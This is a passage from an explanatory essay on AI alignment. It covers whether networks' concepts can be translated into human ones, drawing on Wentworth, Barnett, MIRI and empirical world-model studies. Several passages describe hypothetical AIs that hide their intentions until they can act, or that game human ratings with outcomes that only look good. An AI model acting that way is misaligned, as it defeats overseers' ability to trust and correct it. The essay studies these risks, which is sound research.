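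Developers would then train the network on a task that stands in for good behaviour, such as earning high ratings from people. The ratings are an imperfect proxy for what people value. But the network already has a model of those values, and using it is an easy way to score well. If training settles on using that model, the network ends up with a better guide to people's values than the ratings used to train it. Wentworth gave this a 10 to 20% chance, assuming the simple embedding exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall figure.

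He therefore doubted that training would use the concept much more than he doubted that the network would have it. He thought the most likely failure was a system that only appears to work. Developers try something, check whether the behaviour seems right, and try again, which can select for seeming right even if nobody intends any deception. A network that predicts people also has to model what they will say they like, and that model may fit the ratings better than a model of their values does. One reader suggested disabling the model of what people will say they like during the later training, hoping it would be easier to find than the values themselves, but didn't expect the idea to work.

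Wentworth later explained that the 70% covered both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the claim that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. By then he had raised the figure to at least 85%. He treated whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction as a separate question. A network could have clear concepts of pain, friendship and promises but no single concept of how people weigh them against each other.

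In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth described what he would expect if the hypothesis failed. To keep the argument short, he supposed that a powerful AI couldn't represent human concepts faithfully at all, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. Nobody could then give it human values, and it couldn't reliably follow instructions because it couldn't represent what they meant. It also wouldn't accept correction unless corrigibility were such a natural concept that even a very alien mind would have it.

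An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever it counted as humans, and it might replace us with something that used fewer resources. Researchers looking inside it would find, at best, weak correlations that broke down in new conditions. The mismatch would grow as the AI became more powerful. The AI would also see that its goals were bound to diverge from ours, so it would have reason to hide its intentions until it could act on them. Wentworth thought a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about concepts, but the 10 to 20% chance he gave to Yudkowsky's being right still makes up a large part of his estimate of the danger.

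If it does hold, most human concepts have a faithful translation of manageable length, and all of those options become possible again, but somebody still has to find the translation and use it. Yudkowsky replied that even with a manageable translation, he doubted that machine learning could robustly aim an AI at what its builders intended, and he guessed that more of the disagreement lay there. Wentworth answered that they hardly disagreed on that point, because he didn't expect ordinary training to do it either. He hoped instead for approaches such as retargeting the search, in which researchers would find the part of a system that searches for plans and give it a new target in the system's own concepts. To do that, they would need to know which of those concepts matched what they wanted.

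### Asking a language model what is good

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett made a more direct argument from the behavior of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year. The model gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when they had put it badly. Barnett concluded that value identification, the problem of specifying which outcomes are good as distinct from getting a system to pursue them, was easier than MIRI had suggested.

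MIRI's researchers had often explained alignment with stories about wishes that go wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's, someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene pretty realistic as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail at tasks like filling the cauldron.

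Barnett took care not to accuse MIRI of having thought that an AI wouldn't understand people. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. He was impressed that GPT-4 stated its judgements openly, and that they were about as good as an average person's. Developers could therefore ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the value function, which is the part of a planner that scores outcomes. Barnett accepted one participant's summary that human values are so complex that writing them out would take a great many bits, while an instruction to ask GPT what's good takes very few.

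People on MIRI's side replied that an instruction to call a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks that instruction solves part of alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would know little about the decision and would be slower and less capable than the AI asking. A language model built into the system could use everything the system knew, and the system could consult it at every step.

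GPT-4 judges outcomes that someone has described in words, whereas MIRI's researchers had wanted a function that could take a purely physical description of the universe and return its value. A description in words already uses human concepts. An AI that plans with its own model of the world has to produce that description first, and if it describes only what the camera will show, even a judge with perfect values will approve the theft of the diamond. Building the language model into the planner removes the need to pass descriptions between two systems, but the model may still leave out some of what it has worked out when it describes an outcome.

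Yudkowsky thought Barnett had misread the older argument. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of value mattered because someone has to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and predicting human preferences accurately doesn't do that. He compared the help it gives to that of smooth ball bearings in building a perpetual motion machine.

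He also doubted that anyone should want a model of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He preferred to instil limited goals, such as corrigibility or low impact on the world, but thought the training text didn't contain these, because people don't have such values themselves. Another participant disagreed, arguing that people write about these goals and that corrigibility mostly elaborates on "keep doing what these people say".

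Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, expected preferences to be harder to instil than knowledge because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs. A reasoning flaw that causes errors in biochemistry will probably worsen the system's predictions in economics too, so training has many chances to correct it. But a system can be indifferent to human welfare without being any worse at either subject.

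A critic answered that training corrects whatever developers decide to penalise, so if half of the training examples reward good conduct, the system loses as much reward for bad conduct as for a false belief. Bensinger replied that a system whose real goal was to compute digits of pi would earn just as much reward as one that valued good conduct, if it believed that acting well would serve its goal. The critic countered that feedback gets more detailed as training goes on. For example, a system that has learned never to lie can learn from further penalties that it should lie to Nazis.

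Bensinger's argument resembles the one about prediction errors and human labels, but it concerns motives rather than reports. The critic's point is strongest when developers can recognise bad conduct.

### What people say and what they would endorse

Soares's reply was more relevant to the question of translation. He thought the hard part was singling out something that would remain good when a very powerful system pursued it, and that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does wouldn't accomplish this. He didn't think the hard part had ever been getting an AI to call for help when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre.

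He recalled an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's. An AI wonders whether its objective is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to, so it constructs an outcome that looks good to people but isn't. They rate it highly, and the AI concludes that it should pursue their approval. The AI understands the difference between the two objectives, but as with the SmartVault, people's ratings lead it to the wrong one.

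Barnett asked whether ordinary people could single out what is worth pursuing. He thought that if they could, GPT-4 nearly could too. Soares answered that people can't do it directly, at least not in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent planner. He said sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by having the AI work out what they would want after much more thought. But if developers instead pointed the AI at a language model's picture of a person, small errors in how it models that person's moral reflection could compound into very different futures. Soares added that choosing a good target was less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest was getting an AI to aim at any chosen target.

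Barnett also wanted a prediction, ideally of something people could do and models still couldn't by 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on data from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with the idea of indirection by themselves, though he considered the test only loosely relevant.

Another participant thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in some situation. MIRI's researchers meant something closer to what people would endorse after a long process of improved reflection, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Anyone can learn the values people state by asking GPT-4 or a stranger. Working out what people would endorse on reflection requires new moral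 ideas, which this participant thought was about as hard as making original scientific discoveries and far beyond GPT-4. The participant also wasn't sure that the idea of such values was coherent.

The participant quoted a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases the future could contain, so no set of training examples could fully define "good". Barnett agreed that the full problem, as Yudkowsky conceived it, required more than ordinary human judgement. But MIRI's researchers had also advised building AI systems for limited tasks first, and they had expected even those tasks to be hard to specify, such as curing cancer without killing patients or causing other harm. Barnett considered GPT-4's grasp of what users intend to be substantial progress on such problems.

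Barnett has the stronger argument on limited tasks. When a user can describe what she wants and recognise a bad result, training on human text supplies most of the translation she needs, which the older stories about genies and brooms gave little reason to expect. But this success depends heavily on her ability to recognise a bad result. GPT-4's good answers don't show how a system would describe an outcome that nobody could check, so they don't refute that part of the split claim. If "human values" means what people would endorse on reflection, there may not yet be a finished human concept for a translation to match.

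The broader dispute resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. One critic read the book as arguing that machine learning would produce AIs with strange, alien motivations, and that humanity would end as a result. The critic denied that the conclusion follows, and also took seriously the possibility that AI systems are somewhat human-like by default because of how developers train them. If an AI with odd motives can still be safe, people might not need an exact translation of their values, though they would still need to find out what its motives were.

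### Worst cases and typical cases

Some researchers doubt that thinking about ontology identification helps at all. One of them compared it to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Every successful AI system has to get around this limit, which is possible because real problems have regularities that most possible problems lack. But hardly anyone has built a better system by thinking about the theorems. The researcher also mentioned NP-hard problems, many of which are easy to solve in the typical case even though nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. A predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics might likewise be a worst case that developers never encounter.

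Animals offer some support for this view because they solve something like the diamond problem when they look for food. The appearance of a meal is easy to fake, but the tongue detects sugar and fat chemically, and food companies still struggle to imitate them. A machine might start with a comparable sensor for diamond, but that wouldn't be enough, since the machine could keep triggering it with the same diamond forever. People do come to care about actual diamonds, however, and one researcher has argued that trained agents will care about some part of the real world by default, so the task is to get them to care about the right part. A critic answered that humans may be an easy case. Evolution could make do with crude solutions that work often enough, whereas an AI more capable than its overseers may need one that doesn't fail.

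The researcher who replied to the no-free-lunch comparison conceded that it might be right, and that the simplest method, training a reporter on questions people can answer, might produce the direct translator. But AI developers can ignore the no-free-lunch theorems because they have seen learning generalise well in many real cases. The researcher knew of no comparable record for ontology identification and thought it very risky to rely on success without one. This objection rests on the evidence at the time, so experiments could overturn it.

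The same researcher had once thought that an extremely good psychological model of human irrationality was a difficult but possible way to infer what people want from what they do. Thinking about ontologies changed that judgement, because the model would state people's wants in human concepts, which someone would still have to translate for the AI. Anyone who could do that translation might as well skip the psychological model and use it to get the AI to report what it knows.

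Problems that look unrelated need the same translation. Developers need it to detect whether an AI is considering a takeover, and researchers need it to check whether they have interpreted a neuron correctly. The objector accepted at least part of this and agreed that eliciting latent knowledge was probably more tractable than modelling human irrationality.

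## The case that learned world models are less settled than the split assumes

Someone can know the way from home to the office, and from home to the station, without knowing how to walk from the office to the station. She has two reliable routes but no map that joins them. The split claim assumes that training gives a network something more like a map. People who think the translation comes automatically with the world model make the same assumption, since they expect to find one world model to translate.

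On a third view, networks may predict well by relying on many partial methods. If so, developers have bypassed rather than solved the old problem of how a machine should represent the world, and there may be no single ontology to identify.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Some of the earliest evidence that networks learn world models comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue a list of moves with a legal one. The model received only the names of the squares played, never the board or the rules. But whether a move is legal depends on the discs' colours, which keep changing.

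Li and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations, to look for a representation of the board. Probes that took weighted sums of the activations got more than 20% of the squares wrong, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Probes with an extra layer of calculation had error rates as low as 1.7 to 4.6%. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, they could in some situations change the network's predicted moves, which suggests the network was using its representation of the board.

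In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why the simpler probes had failed. Those probes classified squares as black, white or empty, but the network represents each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, which a weighted sum can't compute. Simple probes worked once the researchers used the network's own categories. This is ontology identification on a very small scale, because the network already had the information, but in slightly different terms from the ones people first tried.

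In a later paper on Othello, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that even a network with a single layer played legal moves about 95% of the time. A simple probe could read the board from one-layer networks, but those networks, unlike a four-layer one, didn't use that information to choose moves.

Other researchers found that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board with a large collection of local rules. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. A person would learn one rule for flipping discs and apply it to every line on the board.

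### World models in an agent's choices

Othello-GPT is one network that plays one game, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more general result about agents that pursue goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probability P that a given action takes the agent from one state to another never changes. They define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities.

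A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as finding an engineer and then alerting her, or a choice between several sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate each P with an error of at most

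√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.024 if it can handle goals of 1,001 steps.

The proof uses bets offered to the agent. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. A researcher gives the robot the goal of pushing the door 100 times and having it open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. If k is 40, a competent robot bets on more than 40, and if k is 90, it bets on at most 90. The researcher raises k step by step, sees the bet switch near 70, and learns that the door opens about 70% of the time.

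The result doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about these chances, even if the agent performs perfectly. But their method still worked in an experiment where the agent broke one of the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the estimates were fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part.

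The theorem is good evidence that a broadly competent agent needs accurate information about its world. It's weaker evidence that the information is organised in one coherent ontology. Richens and colleagues point out that they haven't shown the agent uses a world model to plan. A patchwork of local rules would also satisfy the theorem if it led to the right choices.

The method also needs a list of the environment's states, because the researcher has to define the goals in terms of them. It recovers how those states lead to one another, but not the concepts the agent uses to represent them. Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting world models this way could help people supervise systems that know more than they do. But people wouldn't know to ask about states they don't understand, such as the transistor effect in the SmartVault example.

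### Correct turns from an incoherent map

A network can predict almost perfectly and still have a very poor world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and the only illegal move is choosing a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

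Looking only at the next move misses the problem because many different positions allow the same next moves. Two street corners may both allow a left turn and differ only in whether a right turn is possible two blocks later. So Vafa and colleagues compare longer continuations. Their compression test takes two routes that lead to the same corner and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes routes to different places and checks whether the network allows the continuations that are possible from only one of them.

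They applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes between points where real taxi rides had begun and ended, and another from 91 million random walks through the same streets. In the last row of the table below, each turn had a 10% chance of being a forced detour, in which the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had rated least likely.

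| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Intersections a probe identified correctly | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall; 1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with forced detours | 6% | 100% |

The shortest-route network did very well on the usual measures, and it found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But it usually treated two routes to the same corner as if they led to different places, and a few unexpected turns were enough to get it lost.

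Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether occasional errors could explain this map, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The random-walk network did much better on most of the tests, presumably because its training data included many different routes to each corner. The pattern was similar in Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games passed both tests but one trained on championship games did poorly. These results suggest that incoherence depends a good deal on the training data.

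The network's design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi test and reported large gains from using 48 layers instead of 12. It also used test trips that required less long-range planning, so that poor planning wouldn't be mistaken for a poor map. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues' random-walk network had 48 layers and scored only 0.50 for compression.

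Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in the language models of the time. They gave GPT-4 puzzles about the seating of three people, and it solved every one in which the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. Newer models are more consistent in at least one respect. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) sampled models' answers repeatedly and found that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, whereas models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did. That test covered the positions models state on topics such as AI safety, so it doesn't show whether they would pass a test like the taxi-route one.

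### Two sets of concepts for the same orbits

If a network already has a concept, a few examples should be enough to attach a label to it, as with the toddler who learns the word "dog". Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, until its predictions of where the planets would go next were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The planets moved according to Newton's law of gravitation:

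F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between planet and sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on examples of the force, then had it predict the force in new cases. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted those predictions.

The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law in all five samples, so the test wasn't too hard. Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on a smaller version, although the prompt didn't tell them that the numbers they had to predict were forces.

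Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had apparently learned enough about the board to predict moves, and tended to merge positions that had the same legal moves. What they had learned still helped with other tasks. After further training to judge which player had more discs, a transformer first trained to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

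*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with the orbits partly to how the data was encoded. The original researchers had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random code. The network therefore had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

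Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise so that the networks learned to cope with small errors, and varied how many past positions each network was given. When a network was given only the last two, a probe could read the force from its activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). When it was given 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the R² for the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit was about 0.998. The first network represented orbits through forces, much as Newton did, while the second represented them as ellipses, more like Kepler. The second network made more accurate predictions.

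So networks can learn two different but coherent ontologies from the same orbits. A researcher who looked only for forces in the Keplerian network would find a blurred version of them, and might wrongly conclude that the network had no coherent world model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can find only what someone thinks to look for. Some apparent incoherence may therefore be a failure of translation, which fits the split claim better than the third view.

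This doesn't explain away all the evidence. Liu and colleagues trained new networks, so they didn't show that the original one had a coherent Keplerian model. The taxi networks' errors are harder to dismiss, because a network that gives impossible directions after a detour is wrong about the streets, whatever concepts it uses.

### One picture drawn by two networks

Kumar and colleagues argue that even a network with perfect outputs can be badly organised inside. Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users picked one or more of 15 images as parents, and the site produced variations on them. A small network generated each image by taking a pixel's position and outputting its colour. Each image therefore shows all of its network's outputs, and researchers can draw each neuron's activity as an image too.

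The researchers took a network that users had bred to draw a skull and used gradient descent to train another with the same layout, starting from random parameters, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues to the end, and different neurons handle features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's layers are irregular and patchy, and the two sides match only at the final layer. Changing a single parameter in the bred network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas such changes in the trained network only distorted the picture.

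Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do work that one shared piece could do, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. It seems to have had different procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean it had learned a single procedure or had just seen more examples.

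The skull is limited evidence about language models. The trained network saw only one picture, whereas a language model sees countless examples of the same regularities, and Kumar and colleagues accept that enough data might bring the pieces together. The bred network also had an unusual advantage, because people chose its ancestors at every step. People tend to like symmetry, which appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did. Those choices may partly explain why the network's controls make sense to humans.

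But gradient descent may not have to produce such patchworks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) add a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations. They penalise the first network when the reconstruction is poor, which favours regular patterns without specifying which ones. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more orderly neurons.

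They also tested the method on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with remainders. Networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. One network learned the training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the penalty, networks typically learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth of the steps. These were small networks, but the results suggest that developers may have some control over how fractured a network's concepts are.

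### The reply from performance

An obvious reply to these worries is that the systems work. In late 2026, AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so whatever is inside them is sufficient for those tasks.

The reply counts heavily against one of Kumar and colleagues' predictions. They expected fractured representations to do the most harm in the "borderlands of human knowledge", where there is little training data, and to make models clumsy with new material. Long-open theorems are in those borderlands, and AI systems have proved them anyway. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that errors are unusually easy to recover from in mathematics, because a system can check a proof and try again if it fails, so a fractured understanding might slow it down without making its results wrong. Even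 on that account, the fractures would make discovery less efficient but would not be the barrier that Kumar and colleagues feared.

But good performance doesn't show that a system has one coherent world model. The shortest-route taxi network also performed very well until the researchers forced it to take detours. Success at day-long tasks is better evidence, because these tasks involve many detours. A programmer's first plan often fails, and a system that couldn't handle unexpected events wouldn't finish. The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports a similar conclusion, since it shows that agents that can achieve longer goals must have more accurate information. Neither argument shows how a system organises that information.

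Whether training solved the problem of ontologies or bypassed it matters mainly for the alignment half of the split claim, because someone who wants to translate a system's concepts needs to know how many versions of each concept there are. Developers can build capable systems without a theory of concepts either way, so the distinction hardly matters for the capability half.

### What there would be to translate

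Disorder inside a network doesn't always make translation harder. Othello-GPT updates its internal representation of the board with a patchwork of local rules, but simple probes can read that representation. A translator could use it and ignore the rules. A system can also use several ontologies without being disordered, as long as it can relate them to one another, as an engineer can relate wings to atoms.

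Translation is harder if a network has several local versions of one concept, as GPT-3 seems to have had for addition. In the invented figures for the SmartVault, the direct translator took 400,000 bits and the human simulator took 2 million. If the predictor had ten versions of each concept, and each needed its own definition, the direct translator would take 4 million bits, making it longer than the human simulator. This could happen even if none of the concepts were alien. Even a carefully tested translator could fail in a new situation if the network used a version of the concept that the tests hadn't covered.

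In the worst case, some questions about what the network represents have no single answer. Suppose a taxi network allows a left turn at a corner after one route but not after another. Whether the network represents a street on the left then depends on the route. Similarly, a predictor might treat the diamond as present when it predicts the camera's next image and as gone when it predicts the reading of a scale under the diamond. A direct translator would then have two conflicting answers to report. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty has the same difficulty, because it assumes that the AI's model gives each possible answer one probability.

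Asking a system to write down its world model may not settle what that model is. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested world models that current language models had written for games. Of the 134 that passed basic validity checks, only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference version, and the rest mostly contained extra structure. The mismatches depended more on the game than on the language model, probably because some games can reasonably be described in several ways. A system may also write down a different model from the one it uses to make predictions.

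A theoretical argument supports the view that networks do have one natural set of parts. Many researchers think that a language model's activations are sums of features, each with its own direction and strength. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that under a precise version of this hypothesis, in which the strengths can be recovered from the activations, there is only one way to break the activations down into features. It also reports encouraging tests on two models that turn text into lists of numbers, but acknowledges that such a strong conclusion might make some people doubt the hypothesis.

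If the hypothesis is right, a translator has a definite set of features to work with. But one feature might track whether the diamond appears on camera and another whether it registers on the scale, and someone would still have to decide which, if either, is what people mean by the diamond.

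## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

Wentworth is optimistic about translation because he thinks capable learners arrive at largely the same concepts. Yudkowsky expects their reflective concepts to differ, and he thinks these include most of what people value.

"The same concepts" can mean several things. People can agree about which things are similar but sort them into different categories. English and Russian speakers largely agree about which colours are alike, and both would put sky blue closer to navy than to orange, but Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, where English has one. People can also share a category but disagree about its edge cases. They apply the word "mother" to the same women in ordinary cases, but may disagree when one woman gives birth to a child conceived from another woman's egg.

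Networks represent things as points in a space, so two networks have similar geometry if the same things are close together in both. Similar geometry doesn't guarantee that they have the same concepts, and even networks with the same concepts might apply them differently in unusual cases. A system that guards a diamond has to apply its concepts as we do in unusual cases, because a theft that fools the camera is one of them.

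### A theorem about when a translation exists

Two people can make identical predictions but explain them in completely different ways. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one person can still be sure that the other has the information needed to work out the first person's concept.

They call the two people Alice and Bob. Both predict a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, and they give every possible outcome the same probability. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob with a latent variable Λ_B. Each latent has to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other:

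P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

This condition is called mediation. It means that anyone who already knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.

Alice's latent also has to satisfy a condition called redundancy. Someone who sees only X₁ must be able to work out Λ_A, and so must someone who sees only X₂:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

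To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is redundant. Then X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it is something they have in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine Alice's latent too. No condition weaker than redundancy is enough. Suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. It satisfies mediation, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more by looking at X₁ again. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it as well.

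Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two types are equally likely. X₁ and X₂ are separate batches of ten flips, and Alice's latent is the type of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because once she knows the type, the first batch gives her no information about the second. Redundancy holds only approximately, because ten flips usually make the type obvious but occasionally come out five heads and five tails, which fits both types equally well. On average, a batch leaves about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the type, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

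The theorem survives such imperfections. If Bob's latent falls short of mediation by ε_med bits, and either batch leaves up to ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about hers. In the example, that is about 0.005 bits for any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation exactly. If each batch were a single flip, it would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the limit would be 0.94 bits. That guarantee would be nearly worthless, since the type of coin is only one bit to begin with.

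Now suppose Alice's latent is the type of coin together with the result of the first flip. It still satisfies mediation, but redundancy fails, because you can't tell from the second batch how the first flip landed. If Bob keeps track of only the type, he still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. His predictions are as good as hers, but part of her concept has no counterpart in his.

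A latent can also be redundant without satisfying mediation. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes the majority side in each, meaning the side that comes up more often. The coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side, and the theorem implies that the bias determines it to within about 0.12 bits. Translation works only in that direction, because the majority side doesn't determine the bias. For example, batches with 950 heads and 510 heads have the same majority side but lead to very different predictions about the next batch.

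Temperature is a more realistic example of a natural latent. Someone can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any fair-sized portion of it, and once they know the temperature, they can learn almost nothing more about a distant portion by examining this one. If many human concepts resemble temperature in this respect, an AI system that makes the same predictions as we do will have the information to reconstruct them, even if its own concepts are very different.

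### What the theorem leaves open

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the two observations are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same observations and make the same predictions about them. A system that knows about a transistor effect unknown to humans will make different predictions from ours about whatever the effect influences.

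Even where the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't limit how long or complicated the translation can be. The direct translator in the SmartVault example could exist and still be so long that training favours the human simulator. The theorem also doesn't help anyone find the translation. Wentworth and Lorell note that Alice and Bob would still have to do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which latents.

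The limit on uncertainty is also an average, which can hide rare cases. Suppose the diamond is in the vault on half of all nights, a scale under it always reads correctly, and on one night in 10,000 a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake image of it. Let X₁ be the camera's picture and X₂ the scale's reading. Whether the diamond is there is very nearly a natural latent, since the scale reveals it exactly and the camera leaves only about 0.0014 bits of uncertainty. But Bob may use the camera's picture as his latent, just as he could use the first batch of flips. The uncertainty his latent leaves about the diamond is then well within the theorem's limit, but every night the thief fools the camera, it misleads anyone who relies on it.

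The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect shared concepts wherever natural latents exist, but much weaker reason to expect agreement in rare cases.

### How alike networks are

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their designs, tasks and kinds of data differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either might come to model that world.

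To test this, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to networks trained on images, and the pictures' captions to networks trained on text. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the image network placed nearest to it, then made the same kind of list for its caption. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. Lists made at random would score about 0.01, and identical lists would score 1.

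Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image networks, but the agreement score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference. They also compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under idealised conditions, such a network represents the similarity of two observations a and b as

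log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produced the same ones, pictures would occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences. A network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences would then learn the same similarities. In a small test with colours, similarities learned from images and from text both came out close to the way people perceive colours.

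Most pictures and sentences don't match exactly. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse. They accept that networks can't converge fully if they receive different information.

### Later tests

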